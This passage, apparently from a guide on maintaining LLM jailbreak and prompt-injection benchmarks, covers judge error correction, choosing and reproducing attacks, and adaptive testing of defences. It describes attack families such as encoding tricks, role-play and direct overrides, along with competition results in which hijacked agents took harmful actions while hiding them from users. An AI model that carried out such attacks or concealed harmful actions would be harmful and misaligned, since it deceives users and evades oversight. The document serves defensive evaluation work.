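A maintainer using such a judge would conclude that story-based attacks don't work. As a free check, Bin Safi suggests printing how many replies fall into each class. A count of 330 evasions and nine cases of compliance is a reason to read some of the evasions.

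Some attacks use a judge's score to decide what to try next. If the same judge then scores the benchmark, the attack may succeed by finding replies that the judge wrongly flags as harmful, so the benchmark should use a different judge. False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 100 independent tries that all get harmless replies will produce at least one false alarm on 63% of goals. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. Adding judges helps less, because when all the other judges wrongly flagged a reply, the remaining one usually did too.

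### How judge errors enter the score

Two error rates determine how far a judge distorts the ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge correctly flags TPR × *a* of all replies. The remaining 1 − *a* are failures, and it wrongly flags FPR × (1 − *a*). Together,

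expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

The table applies this formula to the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured for five of their judges.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR if *a* = 10% | Expected ASR if *a* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 90.9% | 64.2% | 67% | 78% |
| HarmBench classifier | 87.3% | 26.8% | 33% | 57% |
| Llama Guard | 39.1% | 9.0% | 12% | 24% |
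| GPT-4 | 90.9% | 10.0% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.5% | 11.6% | 20% | 53% |

Llama 3 70B's verdicts matched the experts' most often, yet when the true attack success rate is 10%, the rate measured with it would be twice as high. When few attacks succeed, even a low false positive rate means that many of the attacks counted as successes actually failed. If no attacks succeeded, the measured rate would still be 11.6%. The problem therefore grows as target systems improve. Llama Guard gives the closest estimate when the true rate is 10%, but only because the many successes it misses happen to offset its false positives. When the true rate is 50%, its estimate is less than half that.

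Error rates can also differ between target systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected scores are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates that produce these numbers are:

- System A: TPR 0.76 and FPR 0.16, so 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- System B: TPR 0.90 and FPR 0.30, so 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

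The judge misses more successful attacks on system A and counts more failed attacks as successes on system B. A reader who knew only that the judge was 80% accurate on both systems would wrongly conclude that A was safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases of this kind. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular style of safe reply for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges' errors can also vary by attack. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to the prompt may produce more confused replies, which some judges count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to report a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

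### Correcting for the errors

Solving the formula for *a* gives an estimate of the true rate:

*a* = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges, with error rates estimated from a hand-labelled calibration set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the equation above. The derivation requires TPR and FPR to differ. If they are equal, the judge flags the same proportion of successful and failed attacks, so its verdicts carry no information about *a*.

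The correction is also unreliable when the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are close but not equal. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², so halving the difference between the rates quadruples the variance.

Correcting one system's score with another's error rates can make a comparison less accurate than leaving both scores uncorrected. In the example above, correcting both scores with system A's error rates gives 50% for A and 73% for B, which widens the false gap between them from 14 points to 23. Fiedler found a real case in which two models answered biology exam questions and a third marked the answers. The marker's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the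 less accurate one look clearly better.

In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ was more stable. It takes the success rate that people found in the labelled replies and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full run and the judge's rate on the labelled replies. The method generally needs labelled replies from every system being compared, so it saves less labour.

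### What the correction gives for MLCommons

MLCommons publishes all the figures that the correction needs. Its judge passed 16.4% of violating replies as safe, which makes the TPR 83.6%, and it flagged 37.9% of safe replies. In the full run, it flagged 18.65% of replies under attack. The estimate is then

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ −0.42,

or a true success rate of −42%, which is impossible. With an FPR of 37.9%, the judge should have flagged about 37.9% of the replies even if every one of them had been safe. Even the most successful category of attacks reached only 35.7%. This is arithmetic on published figures and not a result that Maple and colleagues report. It shows that the error rates from the labelled sample cannot hold for the full run.

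The labelled sample had 859 replies, drawn from 15 seed prompts, ten attacks and twelve systems, while the full run used 264 seed prompts on eight systems and included attacks missing from the sample. Nine people independently labelled the first 40 replies. Their agreement score was 0.88 on whether a reply was a violation, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. A single reviewer labelled the rest, so the consistency of most labels is unknown.

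A different mix of safe replies could explain the contradiction. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of flat refusals and 50% of evasive but safe replies. If a quarter of the safe replies are flat refusals, its FPR is 38%. If four fifths are, the same judge has an FPR of under 12%. The full run may have contained more flat refusals. Maple and colleagues also observe that the labels seemed to vary more with the system that wrote the reply than with the person labelling it, which makes the choice of systems important. They also used the labelled set to select the judge, but that would normally make its measured error rates too low, not too high.

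The true attack success rate is uncertain. If the judge's true-positive rate was still 83.6% in the full run, the published success rate of 18.65% fits any false-positive rate from zero to 18.65%. The true success rate would be 22% at the low end of that range and zero at the high end. The published rate is too high if the false-positive rate was above about 4%, which seems likely because MLCommons accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations.

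Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the problem. If the error rates are the same with and without attacks, the false alarms cancel and

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap,

so the Resilience Gap comes out too small. But Maple and colleagues say that attacked replies are harder to judge. If the judge raises more false alarms on them, part of the measured gap comes from the judge. To find out, MLCommons would need hand labels for random samples of replies from the run itself, with and without attacks.

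### Replacing a judge

A maintainer may need a new judge because the old one makes too many errors, because its provider has withdrawn it, or because a new attack produces replies that it can't handle. The last problem is why MLCommons dropped one attack, which left a whole category without a published result. To isolate the effect of the change, the old and new judges have to score the same replies:

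1. Keep every reply, with its seed prompt, attack, target system and verdict. If an attack produced several candidates for a goal, keep them all.
2. Score all the stored replies with both judges.
3. Have people label the replies on which the judges disagree, and a random sample of those on which they agree, without seeing either verdict.
4. Report both judges' TPR and FPR for each system and each attack.
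5. Republish the old results under the new judge, next to the original figures.

Labelling the replies on which two judges disagree is an efficient way to find out which judge is more accurate. If verdicts are yes-or-no, exactly one judge is right about each of these replies. Replies on which they agree don't show which is more accurate, because both judges are right or both are wrong. But estimating each judge's error rate also requires labelling those replies, since two judges can make the same mistake. The following invented example has 10,000 replies.

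| Verdicts | Replies | Labelled by hand | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 1,500 | 150 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Only the old judge flags | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the new judge flags | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Neither flags | 7,800 | 300 | 6 | 156 |

The attack success rate (ASR) falls from 20% under the old judge to 17% under the new one. The new judge is right on 550 of the 700 disagreements and the old one on 150, so the new judge's accuracy is four percentage points higher (400 of 10,000 replies). The last column sums to 1,606 harmful replies, a true rate of about 16%. The new judge flags about 84% of the harmful replies (its TPR) and 4% of the harmless ones (its FPR), compared with 81% and 8% for the old judge.

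The replies that neither judge flags cause the most uncertainty. Finding six harmful replies in a sample of 300 means the whole group could contain anywhere from about 60 to 340 harmful replies, and the new judge's true positive rate could be anywhere from 75% to 89%. A maintainer who has time to label more replies should choose them from this group.

Estimating a judge's error rate separately for each system and attack takes many more labels than estimating it overall. To measure a false positive rate of around 10% to within five percentage points, a maintainer needs about 140 safe replies from each system. MLCommons has 859 labelled replies, which is about 72 per system and seven for each combination of system and attack.

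Some disagreement between an old judge and its replacement is noise. When Bin Safi ran the reference judge three times on the same 900 replies, its verdicts differed on 12.1% of them, although the overall compliance rate moved by only 0.4 points. Running the old judge twice on the same replies shows how much disagreement to expect from noise alone.

The labelling rules also have to stay fixed. Bin Safi measured the effect of three decisions made after one judge had labelled the replies. One decision was how to label replies that answer the opposite of the request, such as how to protect card data when the user asked how to steal it. Counting these as evasions instead of refusals raised the non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. The three decisions together raised it by 16.3 points, while the compliance rate barely moved. If the rules change along with the judge, nobody can tell which change moved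 the score unless people relabel the old sample under the new rules.

Rescoring stored replies doesn't work for every attack. If an attack stopped as soon as the old judge reported a success, and the new judge marks that reply a failure, nobody knows whether the attack would have succeeded on a later try. The rescored rate is too low, and the maintainer has to run the attack again, if the target system is still available. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the available logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse. If the maintainer kept only the verdicts, the old scores can't be converted and should stay marked with the name of the old judge.

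## Adding new attacks to the suite

A new attack belongs in a benchmark only if the judge can score the replies it produces. That is one of several checks an attack has to pass before its results count towards anyone's score. The work runs in this order:

1. Find candidates in papers, practitioners' reports, competitions and red-team exercises.
2. Classify each candidate by how it works, and give it one place in the scheme.
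3. Choose the candidates that test something the suite doesn't test yet.
4. Implement them, and tune their settings on prompts and systems kept out of the benchmark.
5. Check each implementation against the original result under the original settings, and check the judge on a sample of the replies.
6. Run the new attacks on every target system.
7. Release them together in a new version, with a record of where each one came from.

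### Finding candidates

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review of attacks for version 0.7 of the MLCommons benchmark. The review followed PRISMA, a standard best known from medicine, under which reviewers fix their search terms and exclusion rules in advance and report how many papers drop out at each stage. The team searched four scholarly databases for the years 2015 to 2025 and added lists kept by practitioners, because several important attacks had circulated there before they appeared in indexed publications. A source qualified if it described an attack in enough detail to classify it. The team excluded attacks that need several turns of conversation and attacks that don't transfer to modern language models.

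Such a search is slow, so there is also a fast track for attacks that suddenly become prominent. The security group can admit an attack this way if it agrees that reputable media have covered the attack widely, that practitioners have quickly adopted it, or that an outside standards or benchmarking body wants it tested. The group documents these cases separately to keep the systematic sample clearly defined. MLCommons (2026) also invites outsiders to submit well-documented attacks for future releases.

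Public competitions supply ready-made attacks on current systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and over 60,000 succeeded. The organisers filtered the successes with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and target behaviour, producing a benchmark of 4,700 attacks.

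A later competition tested only prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. The 8,648 successful attacks cost $40,000 in prizes, less than $5 each. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They plan to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such contests as a way to keep testing models that already withstand known static attacks.

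When Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks on all the models, those found against robust models worked on other models far more often than the rest did. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The 2025 competition showed the same pattern. A maintainer with room for only a few attacks should therefore start with those that beat the most robust systems. Capping every model at the same number of attacks works against this, because robust models yield few successes, and fewer than 2% of the 2,679 attacks came from Opus.

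Competition entries also need cleaning before they go into a suite:

- **Some don't work twice.** Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally beaten. Running each one several times before admitting it shows how reliable it is.
- **Many are near-copies.** The organisers removed exact duplicates only. A single participant wrote 63 successful entries from one template, covering 21 scenarios and nine models. If each copy counts as an attack, that template dominates the average.
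- **They are unfair to the model they were found on.** The rerun tested each model on its own attacks as well as everyone else's. By the published figures, at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against Opus came from the 44 attacks selected for having beaten it. Leaving out each model's own attacks would remove this bias.
- **The attackers may have known too much.** Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Few real attackers would, so a benchmark with a stricter threat model can't use the results as they stand.

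### Classifying by mechanism

MLCommons sorts single-message jailbreaks by what they do to the prompt. Its taxonomy has four families, which divide into eight categories and then into seventeen mechanisms.

| Family | What the attack does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | changes spelling or wording but keeps the meaning | edits to a single prompt; changes designed for reuse on many prompts |
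| Encoding abuse | puts the request into a form that safeguards may not recognise | character and encoding tricks; structured wrappers |
| Overt carriers | openly tells the model to drop its rules or play a role | direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | arranges the parts of the prompt so that the harmful request is less obvious | misleading context; assembly from fragments |

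Many other schemes sort attacks by the harm they cause. Maple and colleagues argue that this doesn't help identify which safeguard failed, since an encoded request and a role-play can lead to the same harm while getting past different defences. The benchmark records the type of harm separately, so it can test any mechanism with any kind of harmful request.

Each attack belongs to one category, chosen by its dominant mechanism, because counting it in several would make the suite appear to cover more than it does. New mechanisms get new categories at the lowest level of the tree, and old attacks stay where they are. Moving an old attack to another category could change the score for, say, encoding attacks between versions even if nothing else had changed.

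When an attack doesn't fit any branch of the existing classification scheme, the maintainers write down what is new about it, propose a new branch, and look for other attacks that use the same trick. They then reclassify the whole collection with the new branch included, and keep the branch only if it explains something the old scheme didn't.

The one-place rule excludes prompts that combine several techniques with no dominant one. Jailbreak Foundry, the system that turns attack papers into code, partly avoids this problem by labelling each attack twice, once for how it searches for a prompt that works and once for how it disguises the request. Schemes also differ in what they include. *Guarding the Guardrails*, a paper on jailbreak detection, has seven families, including persuasion and data poisoning, while MLCommons has no family for persuasion and treats poisoning as out of scope. A benchmark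 can therefore cover every category in its own scheme and still miss attacks that another scheme includes, so readers need to see the scheme to know what is missing.

### Choosing attacks that add coverage

MLCommons puts validated attacks for its main mechanisms in a first tier, which counts towards published results. Two further tiers hold attacks for research and later expansion. Version 1.0 aimed for at least one attack in each of the eight categories. It had twelve attacks, each assigned to one of seventeen mechanisms. Eleven remained after the judge failed on one, so at least six mechanisms have no published result.

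One attack can represent its category poorly. Fang and colleagues tested two attacks that share a pair of labels because both obscure the request and try many random variants. Against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, one succeeded 82% of the time and the other never did. A suite containing only the second would have missed a serious weakness. The two might fall under different mechanisms in MLCommons' finer scheme, which is a good reason to fill the seventeen places rather than stop at eight.

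A more direct way to test whether an attack adds coverage is to run it on a few development systems and count the goals it achieves that no existing attack does. An attack that succeeds where all the others fail may be worth adding even if its success rate is low, but one that only repeats what the suite already finds adds little, however often it succeeds.

### Implementing and tuning

Most attacks have settings, and a poor choice can make a strong attack look weak. In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues listed the documented settings of each attack and tried a range of them on the development prompts and models. Human reviewers and language models judged the replies, and the team kept the settings with the highest success rates.

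Their rules bar any model that helped build or tune an attack from serving as a target system, because the attack would be partly fitted to it. Qwen 2.5 7B had helped write the prompts for one attack but was still included as a target, because the hosting service listed it under a slightly different name. The team noticed only after the run.

Maple and colleagues kept the result and calculated how much the shared model could matter. Let *R* be the system's rate of unsafe replies across eleven equally weighted attacks, and *x* its rate under the affected attack. Removing that attack lowers the average by

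(*x* − *R*)/10, which is at most (1 − *R*)/10.

If *R* were 30%, the average could drop by no more than seven percentage points. Maple and colleagues report that even the maximum change would not alter the system's grade. But the limit applies only to the attack that Qwen helped to write. The team also tuned on Qwen, so the settings of the other ten attacks may be partly fitted to it too. For version 1.1, MLCommons will check candidate systems against a list of all models used to build attacks or judge replies, matching them by the underlying model file rather than the name a host gives it.

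When automated rewriting produces a broken or incomplete prompt, MLCommons replaces it with a valid one from another attack in the same category. This keeps the number of prompts per category constant, but anyone calculating a rate for a single attack has to know which prompts were substitutes.

### Checking against the original result

An implementation that runs without errors may still differ from the published attack. The usual check is to repeat the original experiment and compare success rates. Jailbreak Foundry, which Fang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, automates both the implementation and this check:

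1. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper, including its appendices, and the original code if it is public. It writes a specification with every step, prompt and default setting.
2. A coder (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) writes the attack as a module for a shared library and revises it until it runs.
3. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, the coder gets a list of corrections. This repeats until the auditor accepts the code or the allowed rounds run out.
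4. The system runs the attack in a matched setting, with the paper's dataset, target model and attack settings, and the same judge where that is feasible. It then subtracts the published success rate from the reproduced one.
5. If the reproduced rate is more than ten points too low, a different agent gets one chance to find and repair the fault. The system keeps the repaired version if its rate is at least as high as before.

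Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, taking an average of 28.2 minutes each. The reproduced rates differed from the published ones by an average of +0.26 percentage points, ranging from −16 to +20.

The average error of +0.26 points makes the reproductions look more accurate than they are, because attacks that came out too strong cancel those that came out too weak. For example, errors of +20 and -16 points average to +2. The mean absolute deviation, which ignores the sign, is 5.7 points, and six of the 30 reproductions were off by more than ten points.

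The extra repair also raises the average, because it runs only when a rate is too low. It ran on six attacks and reduced their mean shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. That adds about 1.7 points to the average across all 30 attacks, which would otherwise have been around −1.5. Of the six attacks that still missed by more than ten points, four were too high and two too low. The rule makes some sense, because a bug usually makes an attack weaker. But a rate that is too high can also mean the code departs from the paper. Fang and colleagues attribute the +20 result partly to stronger retries, so their module is a more persistent attack than the published one. Triggering the repair at ten points in either direction would treat both kinds of error alike.

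The overall average also doesn't show the difference between attacks with and without public code. In the published table, the 22 attacks with usable code averaged about 2 points above the original papers' success rates, while the eight that the system built from the paper alone averaged about 4.5 points below. In a direct test on five attacks, using the code as well as the paper raised the mean success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The typical benefit is probably smaller, because the team chose some of the five for having reproductions that most exceeded the published rates. Even so, a maintainer should ask researchers for their code before concluding that an attack is weak.

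Chance explains some of the deviations. If an attack's true success rate is 80%, two runs on separate sets of 100 prompts will differ by about 4.5 points on average. A matching rate doesn't prove that a copy is faithful, especially if both rates are close to 100%. Fang and colleagues therefore compared four of the modules with the original code by hand. All four passed, including one with a success rate 13.5 points above the published figure.

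The quality of the result depends heavily on the planner. When the team replaced it with another model, Kimi K2.5, the success rate of one complicated attack dropped from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. A system like this also reads papers and code from strangers, which may contain prompt injections. Fang and colleagues recommend treating both as untrusted. Running the code in isolation is another obvious precaution.

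### Running new attacks on every system

Once an attack works as published, it has to run on all the target systems with the same goals and the same judge. Fang and colleagues did this with their 30 attacks on ten models, the newest of which was GPT-5.1. Average success rates were 78.8% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% against GPT-4o and 71.4% against Qwen3-14B. Every attack succeeded at least half the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

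Attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded only 9.1% of the time on average, and half of them never succeeded. But an obfuscation attack worked 82% of the time, and an attack that disguised the request as work on a report worked 51% of the time. Someone who saw only the average would think the model was safe against nearly every attack.

The most effective kind of attack also depended on the model. Attacks that present the request as code or another formal structure succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks that revise their prompt after each reply did better than random sampling on GPT-4 (71.5% against 45.0%) but worse on GPT-5.1 (26.8% against 50.9%). A maintainer who tests new attacks on a single model may therefore reject ones that would work well on others.

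The run is better suited to comparing models than to comparing attacks, because each attack kept the budget from its own paper and some used far more tokens per goal than others.

### How much new attacks can change a score

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute measured how much new attacks raise the success rate against an unchanged model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes their tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo. This model had been one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks.

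The red team developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tested them on tasks it had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Both were tested on the same model, so the earlier rate was low mostly because the old attacks were weak. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments (travel, banking and the messaging service Slack), although the team had not designed them for those.

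Testing on held-back tasks shows that the attacks work on tasks the red team hadn't used. But the 81% figure can't be fairly compared with other models' results, because the team tailored the attacks to this model. A fair comparison would need a similar effort against each model, and the same problem comes up when testing defences. If a maintainer expands a shared suite with attacks tailored to one system, that system will look worse than its competitors.

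CAISI also fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and added new attacker goals, such as running an untrusted program or stealing user data in bulk. Changes like these can affect scores too. If a maintainer releases them with new attacks, an extra run with only the fixes and new goals will separate their effects from those of the new attacks.

Across five attack goals, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and only 80% with 25, which suggests that some goals were much harder than others. They also differed in severity. The least harmful was sending an innocuous email to a stranger, while others included running a malicious script or stealing and deleting files for ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the success rate for each goal as well as the average.

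### Combining results from several attacks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 goals and four attacks, which succeed on 40, 30, 20 and 10 of them. The mean success rate is 25%. The maintainer then adds a fifth attack that succeeds on five goals, and the mean drops to

(40 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 5) / 5 = 21%.

The system looks safer, although it hasn't changed and attackers now have one more method. To calculate the share of goals achieved by at least one attack, we also need to know how much the attacks' successes overlap. In this example, the first four attacks together achieve 55 different goals.

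| Summary | Four attacks | Five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over attacks | 25% | 21% |
| Best single attack | 40% | 40% |
| Goals achieved by any attack | 55% | 55% to 60% |

The last figure stays at 55% if earlier attacks had already achieved all five goals that the new attack achieves, and rises to 60% if they had achieved none of them. It can't fall unless the earlier results change, which may happen by chance if the maintainer reruns the old attacks.

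The mean is useful for comparing systems on a fixed list of attacks. It uses every result, so it can distinguish systems even when all of them have some weakness. But it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, and it depends on which attacks are on the list. Averaging within each category first makes the mean less sensitive to near-copies. If the fifth attack is in the same category as the one that succeeds on 10 goals, and the other three each have their own category, the mean over categories drops only from 25% to 24.4%.

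The any-attack figure suits a threat model in which the attacker can try every attack, and it shows a developer how many goals remain exposed. In the prompt injection competition, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but hundreds of participants making thousands of attempts broke 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%).

The any-attack figure rises with the number of attacks and attempts, and so do the judge's false alarms. The any-attack figure can also reach 100% for every system and stop distinguishing between them, as it did in the 2025 competition, where participants achieved every target behaviour on all 22 models. The share of successful attempts still differed between models. The best-single-attack figure falls between these two figures and fits an attacker who must use one method throughout.

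If the benchmark stores the result for every pair of goal and attack, a maintainer can calculate all three summaries and recalculate the old ones without the new attacks. Releasing new attacks in batches helps because the scores then change only at known dates. For each attack, MLCommons records the source, place in the taxonomy, variants and settings, code and validation results, but it does not publish the operational details.

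## Testing new defences

The attacks in a static benchmark are fixed before a new defence exists, and the defence's designer has usually seen them and often tuned the defence on them. A real attacker, by contrast, comes after the defence is finished and can study or probe it.

Let *S* be the static attack set and *A* all the attacks that the threat model allows. Since *S* is part of *A*,

highest ASR of any attack in *S* ≤ highest ASR of any attack in *A*.

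A static benchmark measures how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds, but someone deciding whether to deploy a defence needs to know how often attacks adapted to that defence would succeed. The static score is only a lower bound on that rate, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. For example, a filter that deleted any text containing the opening words of the benchmark's attacks would reduce their success rate to 0%, but it would not stop attacks with different openings.

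*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the designer has fully specified the defence, by someone who uses knowledge of it and is limited only by the threat model. If the designer then changes the defence, the test has to start again. One successful attack proves that the defence can fail. If the attack fails, a better attacker or one with more resources may still succeed, so the test gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable the defence is.

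### What happened with image classifiers

Image-classifier researchers faced this problem years earlier. In their standard test, the attacker may change each pixel by a tiny amount, often at most 8/255 of its range, to make the classifier mislabel a picture that looks the same to a person. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run attacks and use the share of pictures still labelled correctly as an upper bound.

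The reported robustness of new defences was often much too high. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published detection methods, and how a later study examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of these relied on obfuscated gradients, and the study's attacks got past all seven. The usual attacks follow the gradient, which indicates the pixel changes that would most increase the classifier's error. A defence that obfuscates the gradient can make it useless to these attacks while leaving the harmful changes as effective as before.

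Designers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen more defences that had been tested this way, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. They needn't take long, though. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an expert's attack that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code, and describes this as fairly typical.

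*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, without tuning them for each model. Three use the classifier's gradients, and the fourth uses only its outputs. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks, and a picture counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but two had lower robust accuracy than their designers had published, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. Even researchers who tried to follow the field's guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), had sometimes overestimated their defences. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any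 new defense" and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

A minimum test works only if defences can't defeat it by accident or by trickery. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, therefore restricted which classifiers could enter their leaderboard:

- The classifier's gradients must generally not be zero, because gradient attacks would have nothing to follow.
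- It must give the same answer every time it sees the same picture. Randomness makes the gradients noisy and changes what robust accuracy means.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because this makes gradients very expensive or impossible to compute.

Defences with these features usually make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. Croce and colleagues accepted that the restrictions might bias the leaderboard, but preferred that risk to listing scores that could be badly wrong.

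The maintainers run AutoAttack on each entry themselves. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and a separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy found so far. New entries need a public paper and the trained model. They can list an entry temporarily without the model, but they mark it "unverified" and may remove it later. An earlier project relied entirely on outside evaluations, and too few arrived to keep it up to date.

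One entry shows why the leaderboard also needs warnings. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. The attack that doesn't use gradients had lowered accuracy much more than the attacks that do, which is suspicious because an attacker with less information shouldn't do better. Croce and colleagues reran that attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then made AutoAttack issue a warning whenever the attack without gradients lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2%. The leaderboard flags such entries as potentially unreliable.

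According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The paper also finds that robust classifiers remain substantially less accurate than ordinary classifiers on unaltered pictures.

### Which rules carry over to language models

The rules about who runs the test and what appears on the leaderboard apply here with almost no change. A maintainer can rerun every defence, mark unverified entries, publish the best known attack result next to the standard one, and count an attacker's goal as achieved if any attack achieves it.

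The warning also applies to hosted language models, though maintainers need a different check because these models don't reveal their gradients. They can compare whether a better-equipped attacker did better. If an adaptive attack succeeds less often than the fixed attacks it started from, its low success rate is weak evidence of how strong the defence is.

Other rules depend on features that language models lack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the limit on pixel changes gave every classifier the same set of possible attacks. For text, researchers almost always allow any input, so the threat model has to state the attacker's limits in words. RobustBench's entry restrictions would also exclude most systems that people use, because chatbots normally generate text with some randomness and many safeguards call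 several models in turn.

Language models also lack a close equivalent of AutoAttack. Automated attacks on classifiers outperform people, but Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that people still found the strongest attacks on language models. Attackers driven by language models have become much more useful since then, though their results are still only a lower bound on how vulnerable a defence is.

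Chatbot defences are also harder to score than classifier defences, because a classifier's label is either right or wrong, while a chatbot's reply has to be assessed by a judge model. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence whose output filter resembles the judge may get a nearly perfect score and still let through the harmful replies that the judge misses. A maintainer should therefore ask which models a defence uses and score it with a judge built on a different model.

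### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, doesn't need a judge because it checks what the agent did. Each of its four simulated environments (office, Slack, travel and banking) has its own data, tools, user tasks and attacker goals. There are 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and Debenedetti and colleagues pair every task with every goal in the same environment:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases.

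For each task, a short program inspects the agent's output and the state of the environment to see whether the agent did what the user wanted. Another program checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. Planted instructions can't mislead these programs, as they might a language model acting as judge.

Attacks and defences are separate modules. An attack takes the attacker's goal and supplies text for marked places in the data where an outsider could realistically write something. A defence is a component of the agent. Anyone can therefore test a new defence against all the existing attacks, or a new attack against all the defences. The benchmark reports how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and the attack success rate.

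Debenedetti and colleagues decided against a fixed list of attacks because any particular attack is easy to block, and also for a reason specific to prompt injection. Benchmarks for classifiers and jailbreaks could at least include attacks optimised against the system being tested. The prompt injections available in 2024 were mostly generic texts not tailored to the model, so a fixed list of them would have been an even weaker test.

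In their first results, repeating the user's request after every tool call worked reasonably well against the built-in attack, but they thought an adaptive attack would probably defeat it. Another defence made the agent choose its tools before reading any untrusted data, which cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. This defence has a limit that can be found without running an attack, because in 17% of the cases the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's goal.

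### AutoDojo

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an automated adaptive attacker to AgentDojo. The attacker, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro), proposes a text to plant in the agent's data. The harness runs the defended agent on the user tasks that involve reading that text and reports only how often the attack worked. The attacker then proposes another text, and after six rounds the harness keeps the best one. The attacker has information about what kinds of defence exist but not about which one it faces, and it cannot access the model's weights or the defence's internal scores.

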